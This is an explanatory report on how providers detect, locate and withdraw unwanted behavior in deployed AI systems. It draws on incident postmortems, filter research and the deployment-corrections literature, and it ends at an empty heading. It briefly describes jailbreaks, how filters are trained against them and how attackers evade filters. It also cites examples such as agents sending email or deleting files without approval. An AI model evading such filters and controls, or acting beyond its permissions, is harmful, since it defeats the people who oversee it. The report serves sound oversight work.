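# How fast and how completely unwanted behavior can be withdrawn from a deployed AI system

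## What are the layers of a deployed AI system, and what counts as withdrawing a behavior?

A deployed AI system is a trained model in use, together with the software, instructions and stored data that surround it. Most now run on large language models, which take in text and produce more text. The company that runs a system sometimes finds that it does something unwanted, such as flattering users, repeating a false claim or deleting files without asking. Withdrawing the behavior means ending it, by any method, in a system that people already use. How long that takes and how much of the behavior's cause remains afterwards depend a good deal on which part of the system produces it.

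A layer is a part of the system that can cause a behavior and that someone can change on its own. The six layers used here are configuration, system prompt, memory, weights, fine-tune and tool permissions. Coarser divisions are common. Engineers often call everything outside the model the harness, and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where an agent is a system that can act through tools as well as answer. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses weights, context and harness. The finer division is more useful for withdrawing a behavior because stored memories and tool permissions are both part of the harness, but different people control them and clearing one doesn't affect the other.

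### One request through the stack

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a programmer's request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

Configuration acts first, because it determines which model will answer and with what settings. In Codex, much of the configuration is stored in a text file on the programmer's own machine. Other settings are sent as fields in each request. Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, describes one such field, which controls how much text the model uses on a task. If the developer omits the field, the model's default applies, which is "high" on Claude Opus 5 but "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5. A developer who omits it and switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 therefore gets a lower effort level, and may also get different behavior. Administrators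 control some settings too. For example, OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model switched off by default in eligible business and education workspaces.

Next, the software assembles the text that the model will read. The system prompt, the standing instructions from the provider or developer, comes near the front. OpenAI's server fixes the order of the opening items (a system message, the list of tools, the instructions) but controls the content of only the system message. The client, the program on the programmer's machine, supplies the tools and the instructions. Notes on permissions, any standing instructions from the user, and a description of the working folder come next, followed by the sentence about the diagram.

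Who can change a system prompt depends on who holds the copy. Codex's instructions for each model ship inside the program, so correcting them requires a new release. Users can also point Codex to a different instruction file. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes text that opens every conversation in the company's own apps. Anthropic updates this text from time to time, but the updates do not apply to the API, which other developers use to build products on the same models.

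Memory consists of records that outlast a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes them as short files that the user can read, edit or delete. Zhou and colleagues divide memory into the state of the current task, accounts of earlier runs, general knowledge, and facts about a particular user. A system can use an account of an earlier run as a precedent, which helps if the run went well but can make unwanted behavior persist if it didn't.

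A stored memory reaches the model as more text. The test setup in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) placed the memory in a hidden message just before the user's question in every request. In other designs, the model retrieves memories itself through tool calls, which is one of the strategies available in *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for evaluating agent memory. A faulty record in these designs may affect only some answers, which makes it harder to trace.

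Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the model processes the assembled text. The server cuts the text into short pieces called tokens and turns each into an integer. It runs the integers through billions of fixed numbers, called weights, to get a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, appends it and runs the computation again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes. Training sets the weights, and they are read-only in use, so nothing in a prompt or a memory alters them. Changing the model setting only swaps one fixed set of weights for another.

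A fine-tune is a model trained further on a smaller dataset to change its style, skills or conduct. It also consists of numbers, either a full new set of weights or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights attached to the base model. None of these numbers is labeled with what it does. Zhou and colleagues point out that correcting a single fact in the weights requires retraining the model, editing the weights directly or training the model further, and that each of these can disturb other abilities.

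For the README request, the model's first output is a tool call, a structured piece of text naming a command that would print the file. The model cannot run the command itself, so Codex runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this loop until the model produces an ordinary message. Tool permissions determine which calls the harness offers and carries out. They consist of a list of tools and rules, such as which folders the agent may write to. Codex's own restrictions cover only its built-in command tool. Tools from outside suppliers must have their own guardrails, and a supplier can change its list of tools during a conversation. By the end of the loop, a file on the programmer's disk has also changed, and later edits to any of the system's layers do not change it back.

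The last column of the table gives invented examples.

| Layer | Kind of object | Who can change it | A behavior that could start there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A flag or short value | Provider, developer, administrator or user, each for their own settings | A default sends hard questions to a weak model |
| System prompt | Text | Provider in its own apps; developers in theirs | "Be encouraging" turns into praise for bad plans |
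| Memory | Database records or short files | The user; the system itself, which writes entries as it runs | A false note about a user's diet skews every recipe |
| Weights | A very large file of numbers | Provider, by training or by swapping the file | The model invents legal citations |
| Fine-tune | A file of numbers, sometimes a small adapter | Whoever trains or hosts it | A support model has learned to deny valid refunds |
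| Tool permissions | A list of tools and rules | User, developer, administrator or tool supplier | An agent sends email without approval |

In real systems, the layers are less clearly separated. In *HEAMS*, a single configuration sets the model, the system prompt and the limits on tools, so one edit can change several layers together. A behavior can also depend on two layers at once. For example, flattery may come from a tendency in the weights and a line in the system prompt that brings it out. Deleting the line stops the flattery but may not remove its cause.

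### Suppression and removal

ChatGPT's memory controls show the difference between suppressing a behavior and removing it. Suppose a user once mentioned an illness and ChatGPT keeps bringing it up. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references but does not delete the chat, file or email that the information came from. This suppresses the behavior, which stops or becomes less frequent, but its cause stays in the system and could produce it again. If the user instead deletes the saved memory, the original chat and every other place where the illness appears, the behavior is removed, because its cause is gone and no later change to a prompt, filter or setting brings it back.

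By this test, deleting the encouraging line in the flattery example is only suppression, since another line could draw out the same leaning.

Claude has the same two controls under other names. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* distinguishes pausing memory, which keeps every entry for later use, from resetting it, which permanently deletes them. When the owner of an organization's account turns memory off for everyone, the entries remain, and Claude can use them again if the owner turns it back on. Until then, members cannot view or delete their entries in their settings.

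The two terms come from research on trained models. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing the effect of training data from a model from keeping content out of its outputs, and counts filters and system prompts among the methods for the latter. Here the terms apply to all six layers, but the difference matters most for the weights. A database record has an address, so someone can find and delete it, but Bogen and colleagues find no comparable way to pick out and delete one piece of information in a model's weights. The reliable method is to train a new model without the data, which is usually very expensive. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning", which strictly means making a model match one that never saw the chosen data. It adds that methods that leave the weights unchanged act as external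 filters.

Even fully removing data from a model's training set may not remove the behavior it contributed to. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a model retrained without a certain phone number might still generate that number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. Outside the weights, the usual problem is that copies remain. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the saved memory leaves the conversation. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats suppressing a response, deleting a record and stopping that record from influencing later actions as distinct outcomes, each needing its own evidence. A claim of removal therefore has to name the parts of the system it covers and be supported by tests that try to bring the behavior back.

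Suppression can still be reasonable, since it is often the only thing a provider can do the same day, and for some purposes it is enough. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that it may satisfy some legal duties, depending on the law and the circumstances.

### The stages of a withdrawal

The time to withdraw a behavior has six parts. Someone has to notice the behavior, find the layer it comes from, decide what to do, and prepare the change. The change then has to spread to every server and client. The sixth part is the time the behavior persists in open sessions and leftover copies that the change has not reached.

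Providers measure some of this for ordinary failures. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, timed the detection, diagnosis and mitigation of 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models. Automatic alarms caught about 74% of the incidents before a customer complained. The slowest quarter of incidents took more than about 32 hours from onset to mitigation in April, and more than about 49 hours in May. Changes to code or configuration took longest because engineers had to validate them first.

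These numbers would probably be worse for unwanted behavior, at least in the first two stages. About three quarters of the incidents showed up as a generic server error, which a machine can count. A flattering or false answer reaches the user as a normal, successful response, so an error count misses it.

Deciding takes time because suppressing a behavior and repairing its cause are different kinds of remedy. A provider can suppress the behavior at once and look for the cause afterwards, but it then goes through locating, deciding and preparing twice, once for the stopgap and once for the lasting repair. Either remedy may also remove some behavior that users want.

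A fix spreads quickly when one central flag controls all traffic and slowly when the faulty text is inside a program on users' machines. Deletions can also be slow to reach every copy of the data. OpenAI warns that memory deletions can take time to propagate, and it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Xu and colleagues treat propagation as a separate step in handling deletion requests, one that can fail by leaving a stale replica, a copy that still holds the old version. They follow it with two more steps, verifying the result and checking again after later updates, because a removed behavior can return.

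Each new message in a Codex conversation carries the whole earlier history. Codex keeps the old prompt unchanged at the start of the new one so that the server can reuse computation it has already done. So when the permissions change partway through, Codex appends a message with the new rules and leaves the old message in place. A conversation that began under a faulty instruction can therefore keep that instruction for as long as the user keeps the conversation open. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version meant to preserve its substance, and that version may preserve the fault too.

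### Exposure

Speed matters because people meet the behavior while the stages run. Exposure measures how often: it is traffic times the rate of the behavior, summed over time. With N responses on day t, a share r of which show the behavior,

exposure = Σ N(t) × r(t).

The measure counts every response equally, so an agent wiping a database adds as much to the total as a chatbot overpraising a poem. For agents with tools, the count needs some weighting by harm.

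Suppose a service gives 100 million responses a day, and 1% of them, or 1 million, show an unwanted behavior. The provider notices after 2 days, when 2 million responses have been affected. It immediately changes the system prompt, which cuts the rate by 70%, to 0.3%, so another 0.3 million responses are affected over the next day. The provider then begins a rollback, which puts an earlier version of the model back into service. The rollback brings the rate down evenly from 0.3% to zero over one more day, so the rate averages 0.15% and a final 0.15 million responses are affected.

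2.0 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 2.45 million responses

About 82% of this exposure came before anyone acted. Noticing after one day instead of two would have cut the total by 41%, to 1.45 million. A prompt change that ended the behavior the moment the provider noticed it would have cut the total by only 18%. The example also favors the provider by assuming that locating, deciding and preparing take no time. At the full rate, every hour spent on them adds about 42,000 responses.

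The result depends on the rollback happening. If the provider stops at the prompt change because complaints have dropped, the service keeps producing 300,000 affected responses a day. Within a week that adds 2.1 million, more than it produced before anyone noticed the behavior. The weights are also unchanged, so if a later edit to the system prompt drops the new instruction, the rate returns to 1%.

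## How long does it take to notice a behavior and find its layer?

In the worked example above, about four fifths of the exposure came before anyone acted. Anthropic has published two accounts detailed enough to time that stage in real cases. One covers its coding agent, Claude Code, in spring 2026, and the other the company's servers in late summer 2025.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began looking into complaints that Claude Code had got worse. Its postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The API was unaffected.

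Anthropic made the first change deliberately on March 4, when it lowered the default effort level from high to medium because reasoning at high effort sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium had been slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, and a dialog in the product explained the change. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and made the effort selector more visible, but most people stayed on the default. On April 7, after 34 days, the company changed the default back to high.

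Nobody had to search for this cause, so Anthropic spent nearly all of the 34 days deciding whether the complaints outweighed the gain in speed. The reversal meant changing one value, but it didn't reach everyone at once. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists the April 7 change only for Team and Enterprise customers, people paying by API key, and users on outside cloud platforms. Individual Pro and Max subscribers got it about two weeks later, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026). A Max subscriber who stayed on Opus 4.6 therefore had the lower default for at least 47 days.

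The second change, shipped on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so that on later turns the model can see why it made each edit. Like Codex, it caches the server's work on the prompt, but the cache expires when the user is away for a while. The server must then process the whole prompt again, and a shorter prompt costs less, so Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. The bug made the clearing repeat on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block of reasoning in each request. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the current turn's reasoning disappeared.

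The model kept working with less and less record of its reasons. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The repeated clearing also caused cache misses, and Anthropic believes this is why other users reported their usage limits draining too fast. The company fixed the bug on April 10, after 15 days. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week, which leaves less than eight days to notice the problem, write the fix and release it. Releasing it probably took little of that time, since the changelog lists at least 16 versions of Claude Code between April 1 and April 18, never more than three days apart.

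The third change was a system prompt instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task required more. Anthropic added it when it released Opus 4.7 on April 16, because the new model tended to write at length. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20, after four days, as soon as a wider set of tests showed that it lowered the quality of the model's code.

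Because these three faults affected different users at different times, the reports together looked like a vague, general decline, and at first Anthropic could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. The lower effort affected everyone who used the default on two models, the bug affected only sessions that had sat idle for an hour, and the prompt line affected a third model as well. By the postmortem's dates, the first two faults overlapped for 12 days, from March 26 to April 7. A Team customer who never left a session idle would have seen an improvement on April 7, while a colleague who did had to wait until April 10, and both could have noticed another decline on April 16. A Max subscriber on Opus 4.6 had the lower effort throughout.

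Using the product internally didn't help much either. Many staff ran a version of Claude Code built for testing new features, not the one that customers had. An internal experiment with message queuing made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. (Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.)

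Idle sessions, which the postmortem calls a corner case, are common for some users. Simon Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post named after the postmortem, counted 11 such sessions open on his machine and estimated that he spends more time in them than in new ones. They may be rare in a test suite, where a task presumably runs from start to finish without an hour's break.

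Anthropic found the prompt line by ablation, removing one line at a time and running the same evaluations with and without it. One evaluation in the wider set showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. An effect this small is easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 70% of tasks and a bad line lowers this to 67%. With 200 tasks per run, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, which is larger than the effect. Getting the standard error down to 1.5 points takes about 1,900 tasks per run, or somewhat fewer if both runs use the same tasks. Ablation also misses cases where either of two lines is enough to cause the harm, because removing one leaves the other in place.

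Some of the pressure toward brevity may have remained after April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) reports that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief in the prompt after that date. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", not the word limits Anthropic described, so the company may have removed the line with those limits and left similar ones.

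InfoQ also describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. The postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her report, but her method is promising because a program can count tool calls without judging whether any answer was good.

### Why crashes raise alarms and changes of conduct often do not

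*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with incidents in its other cloud services. It covers hundreds of thousands of AI incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. The researchers read a smaller set of severe incidents by hand to identify symptoms, causes and remedies. The paper gives times in normalized units because company policy barred publishing the actual numbers.

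Customers and engineers reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in the other services. Automatic monitors detected the rest. The AI services had less varied monitoring, with about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors detected, compared with 74 in the other services. A larger share of their alarms was also false (11.0% compared with 3.8%). Part of the gap is probably because the AI services were new, since almost half were still in development or preview.

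AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate as other incidents, with an average of 1.12 units compared with 0.65. The difference held for every type of remedy. Within the AI services, incidents that people reported took longer than those that monitors detected. A monitor's ticket includes the name of the failing service and often a link to a troubleshooting guide, while a customer's complaint may go to the wrong team first.

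The remedy often did not match the cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe AI incidents, but code changes ended only 7.6%. Even if every code change fixed a bug, nearly two thirds of the code-bug incidents ended in some other way. Rollback ended 15.2% of the severe incidents. Engineers went back to an earlier build or library in 8.9% and undid a configuration change in 6.3%. Improvised measures, such as blocking one user or limiting requests, ended 22.4%, and 19.7% cleared up without intervention. The study measures time to mitigation, so many of its times show how long it took to suppress the problem, and a lasting repair may have come later or not at all.

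Strange output could come from a faulty chip, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse of the service, so a complaint about bad answers is not enough to identify the layer responsible.

In the later Microsoft study by Ranganathan and colleagues, alarms caught a larger share of incidents, about 74% of 156 severe ones, but the mix of failures was different. Only about 5 of the 156 incidents, or 3%, were invalid output from a bad configuration. In the set that Chen and colleagues read by hand, the main symptom in 14.5% of incidents was poor output or a content filter that blocked the wrong things. A service whose incidents are mostly timeouts and crashes will have a high rate of automatic detection, but that rate is weak evidence of how soon its operators would notice a change in the model's behavior.

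Chen and colleagues describe a monitor that raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within 60 minutes. It detects crashes, because they produce error codes, but it counts a false or lazy answer as a success. To count such answers, a provider has to evaluate their content. Chen and colleagues list three methods: asking the model to judge its own answer, training a second model on examples that people have labeled, and asking the same question several times to see whether the answers agree. They found none of these cheap enough or fully effective. Even a method that made no mistakes would need the usual rate of bad answers as a baseline, because some answers are always bad and the alarm has to respond to an increase.

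### Anthropic's servers, August and September 2025

A 4% threshold would at first have missed the earliest of Anthropic's 2025 faults, even if every bad answer had carried an error code. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's account of those faults, it began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The servers were sending these requests to machines set up for a version with a much larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines sent far more requests to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong machine, so some users had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

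Complaints arrived in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish them from normal variation and opened an investigation only late in the month, so noticing the fault took around three weeks. Finding the cause and preparing a fix took about another week, and the company deployed the fix on September 4. The rollout took two more weeks, finishing on Anthropic's own platform and Google's cloud on September 16 and on Amazon's on September 18. Anthropic's public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), had listed the fault as resolved on September 9.

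The second fault began on August 25, with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should be rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of an English answer. Anthropic undid the change on September 2, after 8 days. Unlike most bad answers, these can be detected automatically, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

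A workaround suppressed the third fault for about eight months before anyone knew the fault existed. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024, after noticing that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable next token. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens.

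This fault was very hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic undid the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4. It undid the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing that user reports matched the fault. This was three days after it had declared the problem fixed in the status log. It also undid the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had not reproduced the fault there. The permanent fix replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient.

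Several things slowed the search. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The company had no good way to connect complaints with recent changes, so it did not immediately suspect the August 29 traffic change when complaints jumped that day. Users correctly noticed the drop in quality but placed its cause in the wrong layer. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes speculation that Anthropic was throttling results or had quietly changed its models, but the faults were in routing, server settings and the code that selects tokens.

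| Fault | Began | Reversed or fixed | Days | Longest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7; week of April 20 for Pro and Max | 34; at least 47 for Max | Deciding |
| Discarded reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 | Finding the cause, over a week |
| Verbosity line | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 | Finding the harmful line |
| Requests sent to wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4; September 18 on all platforms | 30; 44 | Noticing, about three weeks |
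| Stray characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 | Not published |
| Dropped likely tokens | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5); September 12 (Opus 3) | About 10; about 18 | Finding which models it affected |

Where the accounts allow a comparison, undoing the change usually took less time than noticing the behavior and finding its layer. The exception was the routing fix, which had to reach several platforms.

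### An order of checks for locating the layer

A tester can narrow the search by changing one layer at a time and measuring how often the behavior occurs after each change. The tester first needs a set of requests that bring the behavior out, and has to run each one many times because a model's answers vary by chance.

1. **The same model through the bare API.** The tester copies the product's system prompt and settings but leaves out its memory, tools and program code. If the behavior stops, its cause is probably in one of the parts left out, and the third check comes next. If it continues, the second does.
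2. **Without the system prompt.** If the behavior stops now, the prompt either causes it or brings out a tendency in the weights, and ablation can find the line. If it continues, the tester puts the copied settings back to their defaults one by one. What remains after that is the weights, a fine-tune or the software that runs them.
3. **In a fresh account without memory.** This check uses the product itself. If the behavior stops, the likely source is a stored memory or a personal setting. If it continues, the suspects are the tools, the provider's configuration and the program.
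4. **On the previous version.** This means an older model if the behavior appeared through the API, and an older release of the program if it appeared only in the product. If the old version behaves well, the cause is among the changes between the two. If both behave badly, the behavior is older than the complaints about it.

In April 2026, Anthropic could immediately confirm that its API was unaffected. That is what the first check tests, and the result pointed to the product around the model. The second check would have found the verbosity line, given enough tasks. The reasoning bug is harder to find because it never appears in a new session, so a tester who rushed the third check would have wrongly blamed the old account's memory. To find a fault like this, the tester has to replay the whole session, including the hour's pause.

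The 2025 faults would have misled a tester in another way. They affected the API itself, so the first two checks would have pointed toward the weights, which had not changed. Running the same model on a different company's servers helps reveal such faults, because customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google never encountered the second and third faults, and very few encountered the first.

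Rare faults also take many attempts to find. When a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a tester needs to send about 370 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The requests should be in separate conversations, because follow-up messages in 2025 tended to stay on the same server, whether or not it was faulty.

Some products now have switches that make these checks easier. Anthropic's *What's new* (2026) lists a safe mode, added to Claude Code in June, that starts the program with all user customizations disabled. Feature flags, which are small settings that the provider can change from its servers without a new release, can complicate the fourth check. An old release that fetches today's flags may not behave as it did when it was new. On November 6, Anthropic (2026) added a setting to Claude Code that stops the program from fetching flags and makes it use their built-in defaults.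 If a behavior disappears with this setting on, a flag is the likely cause.

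## How fast do off switches, filters and settings act?

Once a provider knows which feature is causing the unwanted behavior, it can often stop it by changing a setting, even before anyone has found the exact cause. Many products use feature flags, which are settings the program checks before it runs a piece of code. If the flag for image generation is off, for example, the program skips that code and shows the user a message instead. Changing the flag takes seconds and doesn't change the model. Most of the delay comes from getting the new value to every machine that reads it.

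### On the provider's own servers

A large provider has too many servers for one machine to update them all directly. Facebook's *Location-Aware Distribution* describes an older system in which one machine could send a 5 MB file to only about 2,000 others, and frequent updates to such a file could take tens of seconds to arrive. The replacement arranges the servers in a tree. Each server receives a short notice of the change, fetches the new content from the server above it and passes it on to those below. The engineers aimed for a delay of under five seconds. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, a later account from the same company, now called Meta, says that changes reach more than a million servers within seconds.

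On December 5, 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, changed a global setting at 08:47, and the change reached the whole network by 08:48. It caused errors for customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. An automatic alarm went off at 08:50, Cloudflare reversed the change at 09:11, and service fully recovered at 09:12 (Cloudflare, 2025). Of the 25 minutes from the change to full recovery, about two were spent spreading the change and then its reversal across the network, and 21 passed between the alarm and the reversal.

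A provider can also route requests away from a faulty server by changing the rules of its load balancer, the program that decides which server answers each request. About 28% of the Microsoft incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied needed a hotfix, an urgent change to the software. Many of the others ended when engineers rerouted traffic, moved work between machines or added capacity. Rerouting helps when some servers are healthy, but if every copy of a model flatters its users, the provider needs a different model to handle their requests.

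A faulty update can spread as fast as a correction. On June 12, 2025, a policy record with blank fields spread through Google's cloud worldwide within seconds and crashed the program that checks customers' quotas. The new code had no feature flag, according to the Google report quoted by Willison (2025). Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, according to the same report, quoted in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* (Congdon, 2025), but Cyber Security News reports that deploying the off switch took up to 40 minutes.

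Operators therefore release many settings in stages. At Meta, an automatic system first applies a change to a small group of servers, compares their health with that of other servers, and blocks the change if the group does worse. Such checks sometimes block safe changes too, and adding checks makes this more likely because a change must pass all of them. In a hypothetical example from @Scale, a safe change has an 86% chance of passing three checks but a 23% chance of passing six. Dropping the least reliable of the six raises the chance to 76%.

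Cloudflare's *Code Orange* explains that the company now releases changes to most of its internal settings in stages, with automatic reversal. This makes a repeat of the December 2025 outage less likely, but a provider that stages every change also slows its own corrections unless it keeps a faster path for emergencies. Staging also protects less well against changes in an AI system's behavior, because health checks based on error counts miss them.

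### In an app on the user's device

Settings take much longer to reach a phone, because the provider can't make the phone connect or make its owner open the app. In *MobileConfig*, Guo, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) measured the delay at Meta. When a user opens or returns to one of Meta's apps, the app checks for new settings if it hasn't done so for at least four hours. It normally keeps any value it has read until it restarts, so that a button, for example, doesn't change color while someone is using the app.

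Four hours after a change, 26% of the apps' reads of the setting returned the new value, and after 24 hours 85% did. Meta can push an urgent change to devices before they request it, which raised the figures to 40% and 92%. The gain was small because the app didn't use the new value until it restarted, even if the phone already had it. If Meta also forces the app to restart, the share should be close to 100% almost at once. Guo and colleagues inferred this figure from the design and from tests on their own devices, because a full experiment would have interrupted real users.

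Meta built the emergency push after an error in 2016. A developer changed an app's limit on fetched comments from 25 to 0, and users saw no comments. Engineers quickly corrected the value on the server, but most devices took over a day to apply the correction.

| Route | How soon a change takes effect |
|---|---|
| Meta's servers | Seconds, for more than a million servers |
| Cloudflare's network, before staged release | About 1 minute |
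| Meta's apps, ordinary change | 26% of reads after 4 hours, 85% after 24 |
| Meta's apps, emergency push | 40% of reads after 4 hours, 92% after 24 |
| Meta's apps, emergency push and forced restart | Nearly all reads, almost at once (inferred) |

Smaller developers often rely on Firebase, a Google service that supplies settings to apps. By default, an app waits at least twelve hours between requests for new settings, according to React Native Firebase's *ConfigSettings*, the documentation for one version of the tool. Firebase's *Understand real-time Remote Config* describes an option that skips this wait, but the app stays connected to the server only while it is in the foreground.

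A flag can only turn off code that already checks it, so a flag added today will not work on older copies of an app. About 10% of the installed copies of Meta's largest Android app are more than 217 days old, and 1% are more than 987 days old.

Most AI products avoid the worst of this because the model runs on the provider's servers. Even a two-year-old chatbot app sends its requests there, so a switch on the server takes effect with the next request. Coding agents that store instructions and defaults on the user's machine are more like phone apps. A provider may also choose to apply a change to some customers later than others, as Anthropic did when it reversed the default effort level in Claude Code.

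### The range of restrictions

Companies have other options besides turning a feature off for everyone. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists responses for companies that discover a danger in a model already in use, in five groups ranging from restrictions on particular users to full shutdown. The paper discusses the drawbacks of shutdown in some detail. The other drawbacks in the table follow from how each restriction works.

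| Restriction on | Examples | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block known abusers; serve only approved customers | People blocked by mistake lose all access, and so does anyone not yet approved |
| Frequency | Cap prompts per hour or the number of applications | Automated work stalls; occasional users may notice nothing |
| Features | Filter outputs; shorten the context window; stop customers from fine-tuning | Some harmless requests fail, and long documents no longer fit |
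| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications; limit the use of tools | Careful users in a banned field lose the model along with careless ones |
| Everything (shutdown) | Withdraw the model; cut its power; destroy it | Applications built on the model stop working |

A company can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and someone uses them to destabilize a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers with safety-critical work, such as emergency services. It keeps the old limit in place for several months while it identifies the attackers and adds other controls.

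Shutdown is simplest when nobody depends on the model yet. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its abusive output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate longer to withdraw a model once other businesses have built products on it. In some industries, a sudden interruption could lead to deaths. They propose that companies prepare by writing contracts that allow restrictions and arranging a fallback system for each critical customer.

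Almost every measure on the list suppresses the behavior without removing it. Two exceptions are destroying the model and training a capability out of it, though O'Brien and colleagues caution that a common form of such training only steers a model away from dangerous outputs. All the measures also depend on the developer controlling access to the model. If the weights are public, anyone can run them without the restriction.

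### Filters

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that checks text on its way into or out of the main model. An input filter can refuse a user's request before it reaches the main model, and an output filter can replace the model's answer with a refusal. Each gives the text a score and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. Because the filter runs separately, engineers can add, adjust or remove it without changing the main model's weights, and the change takes effect as fast as any other change on the servers.

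A list of forbidden words is the quickest filter to write, but a small change of wording gets past it. A trained filter covers more variations but needs examples of what to block. Peng, Michael and colleagues showed in *Rapid Response* (2024) that it may need very few. They took one example of each kind of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training), had a language model write many variations of it, and trained an input filter on the results. The filter cut the success rate of those kinds of jailbreak more than 240-fold, and of unfamiliar variants more than 15-fold. Because so few examples are needed, checking the filter against ordinary traffic could easily take longer than training it.

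That check matters because a filter can miss text it should block or block harmless text. Lowering the threshold reduces the misses but increases the false blocks. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported both kinds of error for filters trained on text that models generated from written rules. The share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. Running the filters increased computation by 23.7%.

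When unwanted behavior is rare, a filter can block far more harmless responses than unwanted ones. The service in the earlier example produces 100 million responses a day. Suppose its filter misses 4.4% of unwanted responses and blocks 0.38% of harmless ones. If 1% of responses are unwanted, the filter stops 956,000 of them a day, misses 44,000 and blocks about 376,000 harmless ones. If only one response in 10,000 is unwanted, it stops 9,560 and still blocks about 380,000 harmless ones, or about 40 for every correct block.

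*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that does better. A filter that needs little compute screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic. If false blocks occurred at that rate, the second case would have about five harmless responses blocked for every unwanted one.

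These results concern dangerous requests, which are fairly easy to recognize. Flattery or careless coding would be harder to filter. Whether an answer is too flattering, for example, depends on the facts of the user's case. Attackers also adapt to filters. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers find ways around a company's filters faster than the company can repair them, and the company withdraws the model.

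### Gemini, Grok and Waymo

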